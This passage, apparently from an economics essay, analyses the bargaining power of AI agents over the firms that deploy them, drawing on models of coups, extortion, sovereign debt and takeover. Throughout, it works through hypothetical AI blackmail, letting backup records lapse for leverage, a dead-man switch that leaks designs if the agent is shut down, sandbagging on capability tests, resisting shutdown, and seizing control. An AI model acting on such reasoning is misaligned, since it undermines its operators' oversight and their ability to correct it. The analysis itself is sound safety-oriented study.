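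Removing the instruction to maximize profit didn't change the models' investment choices. But each game was a single encounter with every payoff spelled out, whereas firms that trade for years have reputations to protect. The software also prevented renegotiation when the rules forbade it, which real contracts can't guarantee.

### Replaceability as collateral

When a firm depends on an AI agent, the value it could get by replacing the agent serves as collateral. Hart and Moore's model allows for this reading because "liquidation" can mean bringing in a new manager, in which case the liquidation value is what the assets earn after paying the new manager's wages. The machine-parts firm could switch to another company's model, go back to an older version of the agent, or hire people.

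Suppose the agent's work over the next year is worth $1 million to the firm after costs. The table applies Hart and Moore's rule to illustrative alternatives. The last column shows what the agent could take if it could make the firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Firm's best alternative | Value of the alternative | Agent's share, equal bargaining | Agent's share, final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model, already tested on the firm's records | $900,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
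| An older version of the agent | $700,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Newly hired human buyers | $300,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the firm's next-best choice is the older version, keeping the other company's model tested and up to date is worth up to $200,000 a year, even if that model never places an order. Under the equal bargaining assumed here, an alternative worth less than $500,000 doesn't improve the firm's outcome, though it would help somewhat under other bargaining models.

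The agent's share also depends on its own alternatives. Hart and Moore note that if a borrower could easily replace the assets, the lender could get no more than their resale value. Likewise, an agent that could run on rented servers would lose little if the firm cut off access to its computers, so the agent's share moves toward the value in the last column.

### How the protection wears away

A firm's alternatives to an AI agent lose value when nobody uses them. If the agent handles purchasing, the firm's human buyers find other jobs or forget which suppliers are reliable. An older version of the agent lacks information about this year's suppliers, and the provider may retire it. Records go out of date, or the agent keeps them in a form that only it can use. The agent controls some of this, so an agent seeking better terms later has a reason to let the records lapse now. Meanwhile, the firm's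 accounts look healthier because it has stopped paying for alternatives, and nothing seems wrong until the agent makes a demand.

Companies run by people often develop in the other direction. Hart cites the economist Raghuram Rajan's suggestion that start-ups mature partly by standardizing their work, until no individual matters very much. A firm could similarly limit its dependence on an AI agent by regularly giving some orders to another system that works from the same records.

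Copies of the agent would undercut each other if each cared only about its own computing time, but a copy that shared the agent's goals would make the same demand. The firm would then be in the bottom row of the table, even though it has a perfect replacement stored.

Models from different companies may also behave alike. In Yao and colleagues' games, the same share of sellers adapted in all three pairings of models. The models might still undercut each other, since each followed its own payoffs and those might well favor competing. But a firm that switches models shouldn't expect the new one to be more generous once the firm depends on it.

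### Withholding work and doing damage

So far the agent has only threatened to stop working. Suppose the machine-parts firm, which had $10 million before delegating, has no substitute for its agent, and the agent refuses to place further orders unless it gets more computing time. If they can't agree, the firm goes back to doing its own purchasing and still has its $10 million, whereas an agreement would bring the total to $11 million. Splitting the extra $1 million equally would leave the firm with $10.5 million and give the agent computing time worth $500,000. Even if the agent could dictate terms, it could take at most the extra $1 million.

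This assumes that the firm can return to where it started. If it has dismissed its buyers and would lose $300,000 while rebuilding the department, its disagreement payoff is $9.7 million, and an agent that dictates terms can push the firm down to that amount. The firm then ends up worse off than if it had never delegated, but by no more than the cost of rebuilding, which it can estimate before it dismisses anyone.

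Suppose instead that the agent threatens to publish the firm's confidential designs, which would cost the firm $4 million. Some AI models have attempted blackmail in safety tests. Without an agreement, the firm now has $6 million. An agreement still leaves $11 million in total, which is $5 million more, and splitting that gain equally gives the firm $8.5 million and the agent computing worth $2.5 million. The agent publishes nothing and keeps placing orders, but the firm is $1.5 million worse off than if it had never delegated.

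If V is the no-contract payoff, S the surplus from delegating and X the threatened damage, equal bargaining leaves the firm with

V + (S − X) / 2

The firm ends up below V whenever the threatened damage exceeds the surplus. X depends on what the agent can reach.

According to Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, the only threat in standard bargaining models is that no deal will take place. They add the power to do damage during the talks. For example, a union can neglect the firm's machines, and management can switch to technology that suits the workers less. In their model, both sides foresee where this would lead and settle immediately. Manzini (1999), in *Strategic bargaining with destructive power*, finds that when only one side can do lasting damage, a "harming" outcome is possible as well as the usual one.

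In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, damage reduces what a deal can provide but not what each side would have without one. So neither side accepts less than it would have had with no deal, however destructive the other is. Dasgupta and Maskin contrast this with a 1953 model by John Nash, in which threats change only what happens if there is no deal. The threat to publish the designs fits Nash's model, because the firm would suffer the loss after walking away. The agent can therefore use the threat to bargain for some of the original $10 million.

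### When the threats are credible

An agent that stops work gives up the computing time it would have earned. That loss may be small, and the agent can resume work the next day, so it can show that it is serious by slowing down for a while. The firm can respond by cutting off the agent's computing time. The agent's threat to stop work is most credible if it gets the same computing time whether it works or not.

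Threats to do damage are harder to believe. Once the firm has refused, the agent gains nothing by publishing the designs and will probably be shut down for doing so. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who can't commit to carrying out the threat, or to holding back after a payment. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener even slightly worse off, the victim pays nothing.

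If a competitor would buy the designs, the firm has good reason to believe the threat but little reason to pay, because the agent could take the payment and sell them anyway. Shavell and Spier find that when the game has a fixed last round, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. Extortion is more likely to work if the agent can make repeated demands, because an agent that expects more computing time every month has a reason not to sell the designs.

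These results are reassuring only if the agent can't commit itself to carrying out its threat, and software makes such commitment easier. The agent could set up a program on an outside server that publishes the designs unless the agent cancels it each day. Shutting the agent down would then trigger the leak. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also mentions carrying out part of a threat as a way to show commitment, which here could mean releasing one design.

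Having many potential victims can also make extortion profitable. Konrad and Skaperdas (1997), in *Credible threats in extortion*, model a gang that must invest in its ability to retaliate before anyone knows whether it will. Extortion takes place, along with some violence, only when the gang has many potential victims. A widely used AI model may work for thousands of firms, each a potential victim.

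The firm can also try to bind itself by announcing that it never gives in. Giving in would then damage its reputation, so its refusal becomes easier to believe. A firm that lets another AI system negotiate for it has to choose that system's policy in advance. Under one prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the system should ignore threats that aren't credible and always give in to highly effective ones. This may limit the harm from a particular threat, but an opponent who knows the rule has good reason to make its threats effective.

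Backups protect the firm if the agent threatens to delete its records, but not if the agent threatens to publish them. Paying the agent doesn't end the threat to publish, because the agent can't prove that it has destroyed every copy. The firm can reduce the harm from publication by showing the agent fewer designs, but the agent can't get a supplier to quote a price for a part without sharing the drawing.

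## Seizing control

In every bargain so far, the firm kept control of its accounts, its permission system and its off switch, and the agent could only pressure the people in charge of them. Now suppose the purchasing agent can try to take over these controls. If it fails, the firm shuts it down.

### The price of loyalty

An attempt succeeds with probability p. Success brings the agent a prize, which is whatever it values among the things it would then control. Failure brings a penalty. An agent that cares only about the average outcome stays loyal if

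value of loyal service ≥ p × prize − (1 − p) × penalty

The value of loyal service is the rent the agent expects from keeping its job. The table shows how large this rent has to be when the prize is 1,000, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Chance of success (p) | Penalty for failure | Rent needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 450 |

If delegation gains the firm 50 before it pays the agent any rent, the firm can afford to keep the agent loyal only in the first case. Without a penalty, an agent has no reason to refrain from trying to seize control, even if its chance of success is poor.

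Penalties have the least effect on agents that are likely to succeed in seizing control, because the firm can penalize them only if they fail. To reduce the required rent to 50, the firm would need a penalty of 900 if the agent had a 50% chance of success, and 8,500 if it had a 90% chance.

The prize includes anything the agent could take, even what the firm owned before it delegated, and doesn't depend on how much the agent's work is worth. The machine-parts firm owns 10,000, and delegation adds a surplus of 1,000. If the agent could take all 11,000, the rent needed in the first row would rise from 10 to 1,010, slightly more than the whole surplus. A firm that owned ten times as much would have to offer a rent of about 10,000 for the same work.

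A firm that knows the agent's chance of seizing control is too high can decline to delegate. But if it thinks the chance is 10% when it is really 50%, it will offer a rent of 10 and delegate, and the agent will try to seize control. With a prize of 1,000, the firm then loses 500 on average in pursuit of a gain of 50, and this loss grows with the prize without limit. The firm's best protection may be to reduce the prize. An agent that could seize only 200, with a 10% chance of success and a penalty of 100, would stay loyal without any rent.

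Paying for loyalty can also make it more expensive later. Suppose the agent in the first row saves its rent and spends it on improving its chances, for example by renting servers for copies of itself. If each 10 it saves raises p by one percentage point, the firm has to pay 10 in the first year, 21 in the second, 44 in the third and 93 in the fourth, which is far more than the agent's work is worth. Carlier and Davidson's agent did much the same when she spent her wages on a gun. The firm could slow this increase by paying in a form that the agent can't save, such as computing time that expires every night.

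These figures apply to an agent that considers each year separately. An agent that looked ahead might stay loyal for less in the early years while it waited for better odds of seizing control. Its good behavior in those years would then be weak evidence of what it would do in the fourth year.

### Soldiers and governors

A ruler needs soldiers who can defeat enemies, but those soldiers may also be able to depose the ruler. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that can build an army to keep the poorer majority out of power. Soldiers who attempt a coup give up their current wage. If they win, they rule permanently, tax everyone as heavily as they can and keep the proceeds. If they lose, they become ordinary workers in a democracy, with no further punishment.

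The elite can prevent a coup by paying the soldiers an efficiency wage. Sometimes, though, repression fails and a democracy inherits the army. The voters have no use for soldiers whose job was to repress them, and will disband the army as soon as they can, which in the model takes one period. The soldiers know this and don't believe any promise of later pay, so the democracy has to put the whole reward for loyalty into a single wage. By the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, the lowest wages that prevent a coup are

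elite's wage = d × [p × military pay + (1 − p) × civilian income]

democracy's wage = d / (1 − d) × p × (military pay − civilian income)

Here d is how much the soldiers value next period's income relative to this period's, and military pay is what they would pay themselves if they ruled. In the table, d is 0.9, military pay is 3 and civilian income is 1. No government could pay the soldiers more than 3, because military rulers would give them all the tax revenue anyone could raise.

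| Chance that a coup succeeds | Wage the elite must pay | Wage the democracy must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 15% | 1.17 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 1.26 | 3.60 (unaffordable) |
| 50% | 1.80 | 9.00 (unaffordable) |

Once a coup's chance of success passes about 17%, the democracy can't afford to pay the army enough to keep it loyal, and the army attempts a coup. The elite can still afford to, because they will keep needing soldiers and can spread the payments over many years. The coup disrupts production, so both sides would be better off if the voters could commit to keep paying. In an extension of the model, a foreign threat makes that commitment easier because the democracy then needs an army too.

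A democracy can be left with an army that its voters never chose to build and that doesn't believe its promises of future rewards, so it has to pay the army now or fight it. A firm that plans to replace its AI agent next year is in the same position, because the agent has no reason to believe a promise of rewards after that.

In the model, soldiers' loyalty also costs more when they have more to gain by seizing power. When Acemoglu and colleagues add income from natural resources, which soldiers could seize, democracies become more likely to fall to coups. The effect on rule by an elite is ambiguous, because resources give soldiers more to take but also give the elite more money to pay them.

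The elite's other choice is to have no army and accept democracy. In the model, they do this when an army would often fail at repression. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and became the most stable democracy in Latin America, while the armies of Guatemala and El Salvador seized power. The comparison fits the model but can't establish it, because Costa Rica was also a more equal society.

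Some rulers may knowingly accept the risk of a coup. In another version of the model, the elite are safe from both coups and democracy in most periods. Under some conditions, they then build an army, pay it nothing and tolerate occasional coup attempts. A company could make a similar choice with a profitable AI agent if it expected to be safe most of the time.

Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, also study how a government can control the army it builds. According to Amegashie (2014), in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, the ruler in their two-period model pays an efficiency wage if he can commit to paying it in the second period, and otherwise keeps the army small. For a firm, the equivalent of keeping the army small is to use a weaker agent, or give a strong one fewer permissions, and accept that the agent will get less done.

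Amegashie distinguishes two kinds of loyalty: not trying to depose a ruler, and defending him against others who do. An army may show the first without the second. In 2011, for example, Egypt's army declined to use force against the crowds who wanted Hosni Mubarak gone. A firm that relies on one AI system to guard against another has the same problem, because it needs the guard to report or stop the other system's attempt to seize control as well as make no attempt of its own.

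A ruler can also keep subordinates loyal by delaying their rewards. In *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson 2015), a prince has to deter his governors from rebellion and hidden corruption. The cheapest way is to postpone their rewards until he owes them as much as they can trust him to pay. A governor who rebels can keep what he has already collected but loses what he is still owed, so the debt deters him for as long as it is outstanding.

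As the prince's debts grow under this method, the governors can become an entrenched aristocracy whom he rarely replaces. Myerson derives both aristocratic privileges and constitutional limits on monarchs from this attempt to keep down the cost of officials' rents. An AI agent would similarly have to trust the firm to pay and expect to be around to collect. A firm that met both conditions would make its agent harder to replace.

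### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre deputy

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, is a counterexample to Hanson's claim that economists had not found smarter agents to be harder to manage, other things equal. In its model, a dictator's deputy can join a plot against him. An able deputy is better at judging whether a plot would succeed, so he is more likely to join one at the right moment. Dictators therefore often choose less competent deputies, especially when their own position is weak.

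Under the loyalty condition, a deputy can be much more expensive to keep loyal if he knows when a rebellion would succeed. Suppose a rebellion would certainly succeed on one day in ten and certainly fail on the rest, with a prize of 1,000 for success and a penalty of 100 for failure. A deputy who can't tell the days apart has a 10% chance of success, so his expected gain from rebelling is 10 and the ruler can keep him loyal by offering that much. A deputy with the same goals who can tell the days apart will never rebel on a bad day, but on a good day only an offer of the full 1,000 would keep him loyal.

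This is consistent with the models Hanson had in mind, in which the agent can't take control at all, but it means that his finding about smarter agents depends on that restriction. A firm that can't rule out an attempt to seize control may do better with an AI agent that is good at purchasing but poor at judging how well the firm guards its passwords. It is doubtful that developers can separate those abilities, because both rely on general skill with software and on understanding how people behave.

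### Child kings and their ministers

Hanson's own example was a twelve-year-old monarch with capable ministers. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took his throne in 1483. In 1629 the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief minister after 36 days. But people remember such cases because they are dramatic. Henry III of England became king at nine, during a civil war and a French invasion, and kept his throne largely because his regent, William Marshal, was loyal and very able.

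Manuel Eisner's *Killing Kings* (2011) gives a better idea of the risk from a larger sample, the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22% died violently, and about 15% were murdered. That is roughly one murder for every hundred years of rule, though the rate fell considerably over the period. The murder rate includes killings by relatives and foreign rivals as well as by ministers, and leaves out rulers who lost power but survived.

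An annual risk of 1% is high for a person but may be tolerable for a firm. If the machine-parts firm had a 1% chance each year of losing its $10 million, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, well below the $700,000 it hoped to gain from its agent. The record supports Hanson to that extent, since most kings survived their ministers. But a risk that a firm can bear may not be acceptable if the loss would fall on everyone at once and nobody could recover from it.

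In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer lost their thrones where the eldest son inherited. They argue that nobles have little reason to stay loyal to an aging king if nobody will reward them after he dies. Naming an adult heir solves that problem but creates a rival who may not want to wait. An eldest son is usually so much younger than the king that he can wait. Nobles with no clear heir to reward them have the same problem as the soldiers of the new democracy, because the person making the promise won't be there to keep it.

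None of these totals settles Hanson's question. That would require comparing how many child rulers lost power under able ministers and under mediocre ones. Even then, the ablest regents were human, so their ability could take them only so far because they needed other people to follow their orders and they grew old.

### Promises that a stronger party can't keep

The political scientists James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explain some wars as the result of a *commitment problem*. A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Its neighbor may therefore attack while it still has a chance of winning, even though both countries would prefer today's terms to a war.

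The same can happen without violence. Suppose a firm and its AI agent create 100 a year, of which the firm gets 60. An upgrade would raise the total to 200 but make the agent so hard to replace that it could bargain the firm down to 20. The agent would promise the firm 100, which would leave both better off than they are now. But the firm could not hold the upgraded agent to that promise, so it cancels the upgrade and both lose the extra value.

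*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. In its model, people and an AI divide resources in two periods. After the first, people can either halt the development of a more capable and independent AI and keep the existing terms, or let it continue and bargain again with the new AI. They halt development if they expect the new bargain to leave them worse off. Halting becomes more likely as the new AI needs people less, gains bargaining power, or could do them more harm if talks broke down.

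If the AI could commit in advance to a later division of the gains, people would never halt when both sides could have gained from continuing. Mohseni warns that whatever binds the AI would have to keep working even though the AI may learn to outwit it. The terms would also depend on bargaining, so people should settle them while they still have the power to halt.

In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI that cares somewhat about people makes the problem worse. The AI becomes fifty times as capable between the two periods, and Mohseni tries many combinations of how little it needs people and how much bargaining power it has. When the AI gives no weight to people's welfare, people halt wastefully in 65% of the combinations. At a weight of 80%, the share rises to 86%, because the first bargain is better for people and they have more to lose. The share falls to 43% at a weight of 99%, and to zero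 at 99.8%. These shares of combinations don't measure how likely a halt is, and the weights depend on how one measures each side's welfare.

Mohseni treats humanity as a single party that can stop whenever it likes. But a company that halted alone might only let a competitor take the lead. If people can't halt together, they may go ahead even when they expect to do worse under the new terms.

The agent can also be the weakening party. An AI system that expects its operator to replace it soon will never have a better chance to seize control than it has now, so it may be tempted to act early for the same reason as the declining country.

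### Why a well-meaning AI might hide its abilities

People can halt an AI at the right time only if they know how capable it is. Mohseni also models a test that an AI can fail on purpose, though doing so leaves it somewhat worse off. The test sometimes detects this. People would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell whether it has good aims.

Suppose one new AI in ten is highly capable, and half of the capable ones have bad aims. People gain 10 from a weak AI and 20 from a capable AI with good aims, but lose 100 to a capable AI with bad aims. A capable AI is worth −40 to them on average, so they halt any AI they know is capable. If the test catches 20% of the AIs that hide their ability, a capable AI has an 80% chance of continuing if it hides and no chance if it shows its ability. So all the capable AIs hide, as long as the drawbacks of hiding are small enough.

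People still let an AI continue if it looks weak, because most AIs that look weak are weak. On average, people gain 5.8 from each new AI, compared with 9 if every AI performed honestly and they halted the capable ones. People would stop trusting weak results if more than about 24% of new AIs were highly capable, according to Mohseni's formula.

In this model, an AI with good aims also hides its ability, because it values continuing to run and knows that people would benefit if they let it. Concealing ability is therefore not evidence of bad aims. This result depends on Mohseni's assumption that ability and aims are unrelated, whereas Bergemann and colleagues found that tests work well if more capable agents also tend to have better aims. It also depends on a rule that halts every AI known to be capable. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on ability alone. If people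 could check AIs' aims and let those with good aims continue, those AIs would have a reason to show what they could do.

### When shutdown gives an agent a reason to fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, looks at the decision from the agent's side. The agent earns a reward of 1 in every step that it keeps running, and people may shut it down permanently in any step. It can also pay a one-time cost to take control, after which nobody can shut it down. The most it would pay is

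d / (1 − d) − 1 / (1 − d × (1 − h))

where d is how much it values the next step relative to the present one and h is the chance of shutdown in each step. The first part is what it expects after taking control, and the second is what it expects if it never does.

| Value of the next step (d) | Chance of shutdown per step (h) | Most the agent would pay to take control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
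| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Nothing |

A patient agent would give up almost 49 steps of reward to remove a 1% risk of shutdown, but an impatient one wouldn't try to remove even a 50% risk of shutdown by the next step.

Saklakov concludes that an agent with no aversion to harming people will almost inevitably want to take control, but the paper's six illustrative cases support a weaker claim. The agent prefers confrontation in only two of them. In the others, it would lose too much by confronting or is too impatient. The model also assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended the agent's rewards, the agent in the first row would need at least a 51% chance of success before it tried, even if it lost nothing else by trying.

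Shutdown in this model happens at random, however the agent behaves, so the risk of it makes loyal service less valuable and control more attractive. In the first two rows, cutting a loyal agent's risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% reduces what it would give up for control by more than four-fifths. If people shut down only agents that misbehaved, a loyal agent in this model would have no reason to fight. But they would need to detect misbehavior reliably, and they sometimes want to shut down a well-behaved agent, for example to replace it with a better one.

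Saklakov then lets people respond. If both sides know that the agent would lose nothing by taking control, people shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. If the agent would be worse off taking control, people can leave it running. If they shut it down early, they lose the benefits of its work, which is a bounded loss, but the loss is unbounded if they wrongly believe that the agent would rather cooperate. Saklakov notes that checking whether a complex agent would rather cooperate may take more computation than anyone can perform.

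### What the agents in these models want

Each of these results depends on what the modeler assumed the agent wants. The soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model want income, and ruling pays more than any other job. Saklakov's agent gets the same reward per step whoever is in charge, so its only motive for taking control is to avoid shutdown. Saklakov defines an *aligned* agent as one that loses more from confrontation than it could ever gain. The result that such an agent never chooses confrontation is therefore true by definition and doesn't help anyone build one.

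Saklakov relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues to argue that most agents would resist shutdown. Turner's group proved that in many environments, the best strategy for almost any randomly chosen reward function avoids shutdown. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, and a trained system needn't follow the best strategy for any reward function. The theorem doesn't answer the question Christiano left open, which is how often training produces an agent that seeks influence.

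In Mohseni's model, the AI gives some weight to people's welfare and the rest to a goal of its own, which more resources always help it achieve. Mohseni also assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, its goal gains more from each extra unit of resources relative to what people gain, so its concern for people must be almost perfect before they can safely let development continue. In the two-period example, the later AI must give people's welfare a weight of about 99.5% if it has nearly all the bargaining power. If its goal gained a hundredth as much from each unit, and people had just as much to lose, the same formula would require only about 67%.

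An agent with modest or short-term goals would have less to gain from control, so the firm could pay it less to stay loyal. If control were worth nothing to the agent, the firm wouldn't have to pay for loyalty at all, however likely an attempt to seize control was to succeed.

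## Whether cooperation can last without an outside enforcer

An agent that could break an agreement and escape any penalty may still keep it, because the relationship it would lose is worth more than what it would gain. Economists call this a *self-enforcing agreement*. It needs no court, manager or off switch, since the injured side only has to stop cooperating.

### How patience can replace a court

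*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a buyer and a seller, whose payoffs also fit the machine-parts firm and its AI agent. Each month the firm provides computing time and the agent does the purchasing, and neither learns until the end of the month whether the other kept its word. If both did, each gains 3. If only one did, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheated, each gains 1. In a single month, each gains more by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and gain 1 each. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

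Now let the game repeat every month with no fixed end, and let each side stop cooperating for good once the other has cheated. If d is how much the agent values next month relative to this one, keeping its word forever is worth 3 / (1 − d). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later month. The agent keeps its word if

3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. When d is 0.6, keeping its word is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. When d is 0.4, the figures are 5 and about 5.7, so the agent cheats. For any monthly payoff C from cooperating, one-time payoff B from betrayal and monthly payoff P afterwards, cooperation lasts if

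d ≥ (B − C) / (B − P)

as long as P is lower than C.

The number d reflects both an agent's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. An agent that gives next month 95% of the weight of this one, but has an even chance of being replaced before then, has a d of only 0.475 and will cheat. A known end date is worse. Both sides cheat in the last month because they have no future cooperation to lose. For the same reason they cheat in the month before, and so on back to the first month.

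If the agent could take 1,000 by cheating instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.998. Patience protects the firm only if betrayal leaves the agent worse off in later months. If the agent would get 3 or more a month after betraying the firm, no amount of patience would keep it honest. Patience can even make betrayal more likely. In Saklakov's model, patient agents would give up the most to take control, because their rewards continue afterwards.

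### Why losing future credit may not be enough

Loans to foreign governments are a natural test of self-enforcing agreements, because lenders usually can't seize much if a government stops paying. A common explanation was that governments repay so that they can borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) prove that under fairly general conditions this motive can't support any lending to a small country, because a country that defaults can still save.

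Suppose a country alternates between good and bad years. In each bad year it borrows 100, and in the next good year it repays 110. In its first good year it could instead default, keep the 110, and deposit 91 of it in a foreign bank that pays the same 10% interest. It would then have 100 in the following bad year. If it repeats the deposit every good year, it can spend as much in each bad year as before and 19 more in each good year. Lenders who foresee the default won't make the first loan.

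The general proof covers countries with uncertain incomes, which can replace loans with insurance that they pay for in advance. If creditors can punish a defaulter directly, such as by seizing its assets abroad or obstructing its trade, they can lend up to the value of those punishments, and a reputation for repaying does not raise that limit. Bulow and Rogoff cite historical research in which a country's access to credit seemed to depend on its trade and the size of its economy rather than on its repayment record.

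The argument only works if the country can turn to other lenders. If its present lender offers something the others don't, the threat of losing that lender can support a debt as large as the cost of switching. The country also needs a bank that will return its deposit. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the investors' countries would force the bank to return it, though the country could also stockpile gold.

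Like the defaulter, an AI agent that breaks a deal may be able to use the computing power it was supposed to hand over, or trade it to someone else. A firm's threat never to deal with the agent again therefore deters it only to the extent that the agent needs something from the firm that it can't store or get elsewhere.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that very capable AIs would need people's cooperation. They expected research on self-enforcing contracts to be of little help, because an AI that police and armies can't restrain probably has little to gain from repeated dealings with people. It could copy itself to do the work, force people to do it, or cooperate with other AIs.

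### Thompson's case for optimism

The economist Henry Thompson takes the opposite view in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He accepts the pessimists' assumptions that the AI is far stronger than people, seeks resources and gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it.

The benchmark is a single encounter in which people can still punish the AI, but doing so also harms them. They punish it only if the theft would harm them more than punishing it would. The AI therefore buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals it otherwise. Thompson compares the result to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. But the AI could exploit this tolerance by keeping the harm from each theft slightly below the harm people would suffer by punishing it.

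In the first extension, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. The game now repeats, and the AI can *skim*, which means taking little enough that people still find it worthwhile to stay. Suppose skimming brings the AI 40 every year, while taking everything brings 100 this year but only 20 a year afterward, because the people who lost everything leave. By the formula above, the AI will skim if d is at least 60 / 80, or 0.75.

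Moving offers this protection only if the rivals don't collude and would take less than everything. Thompson assumes they would take less, perhaps because they need less zinc or are kinder.

Thompson therefore turns to a single dominant AI that people can't escape. The argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a secure ruler has an *encompassing interest* in his subjects' prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. The condition is the same as before, except that income falls because people produce less, not because they leave. The payoffs in the table are still 100 for taking everything and 40 a year for taxing.

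| AI's yearly income after taking everything | Smallest d at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 38 | 0.97 |
| 40 or more | None |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from backups. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people produce more. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, because such systems should be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful AI that doesn't care about next year would take everything now.

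An AI with backups can still be impatient. If it expects a rival to displace it next year, it has little reason to preserve the tax base.

The last extension removes the AI's long-term stake. The AI has only one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people's output. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People first decide how much to mine. If they mine a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they mine only what they need. The AI can then steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they haven't mined yet. If it pays, they deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

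The AI has to wait for delivery, so it pays only if it is patient enough. If the trade is worth 10 to the AI and it could earn 6 elsewhere, it pays when its discount factor d is at least 0.6. A less patient AI doesn't trade with people, and they stay at subsistence.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. This corrects the claim that a powerful AI with the wrong goals must destroy people whatever its incentives. But the table shows that how much the AI could earn without people matters just as much. If it could earn 40 a year by running the mines itself, it would take everything however patient it was.

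Thompson thinks the AI would still want human labor because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI could inspect a mine better than any person, but could use the same computing time to do $1,000 of engineering work. It would do better to pay a person $50 for the inspection. This works as long as computing power is scarce and the AI can't get more of it by taking the land and energy that keep people alive. The economics writer Noah Smith, who also expects people to keep well-paid jobs, recognizes that exception.

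Withholding work also protects people only if the AI can't force them to work. Thompson treats slavery as a variation on the dominant ruler. A patient owner would feed, educate and care for people if that raised the value of their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. So "avoiding catastrophe" in these models can include permanent slavery.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people make. It would have little reason to steal, but it might do enormous damage as a side effect of its own projects. People could then pay it to stop, if both sides could define and enforce the deal cheaply enough. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since this AI doesn't want their goods.

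### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein reach a similar hope through a legal argument. Under present law, an AI's owner can delete or retrain it at will. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike before it does.

In their model, people and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with much higher stakes than usual, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI with further punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

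A treaty not to attack wouldn't help either, since nobody would be left to sue a side that broke it and won. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be switched off, which could work only for some payoffs. For example, people might exploit the AI but treat it well enough that they got 3,500 and it got 1,500, which each side would prefer to its alternative. But if a lone attacker could gain only 3,999, the two sides would have only that much to divide. That would be too little, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. People would also gain by withdrawing the right later, so the AI has little reason to trust it.

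They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing power, and courts can enforce trades of that size. In the buyer and seller example, if one side cheats, damages and legal costs change the payoffs from 5 and 0 to 2 each, so both sides prefer to keep the contract. Nobody enforces the wider peace between humans and AIs, but either side would lose all future trade if it attacked.

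Suppose trade would add 300 a year to each side's payoff and d is 0.9. Future trade is then worth 3,000 to each, so keeping the peace is worth 6,000, compared with 5,000 for attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting, so in this example trade makes peace possible without ruling out war. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help rule out war too, by giving both sides a shared expectation of how the other will behave.

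Courts could also fine an AI that owned property, but the AI could spend its savings on seizing control. Salib and Goldstein answer that the gains from trade are large enough that the rights do more good than harm wherever they have any effect. That depends on the gains from trade growing faster than what the AI could take by force.

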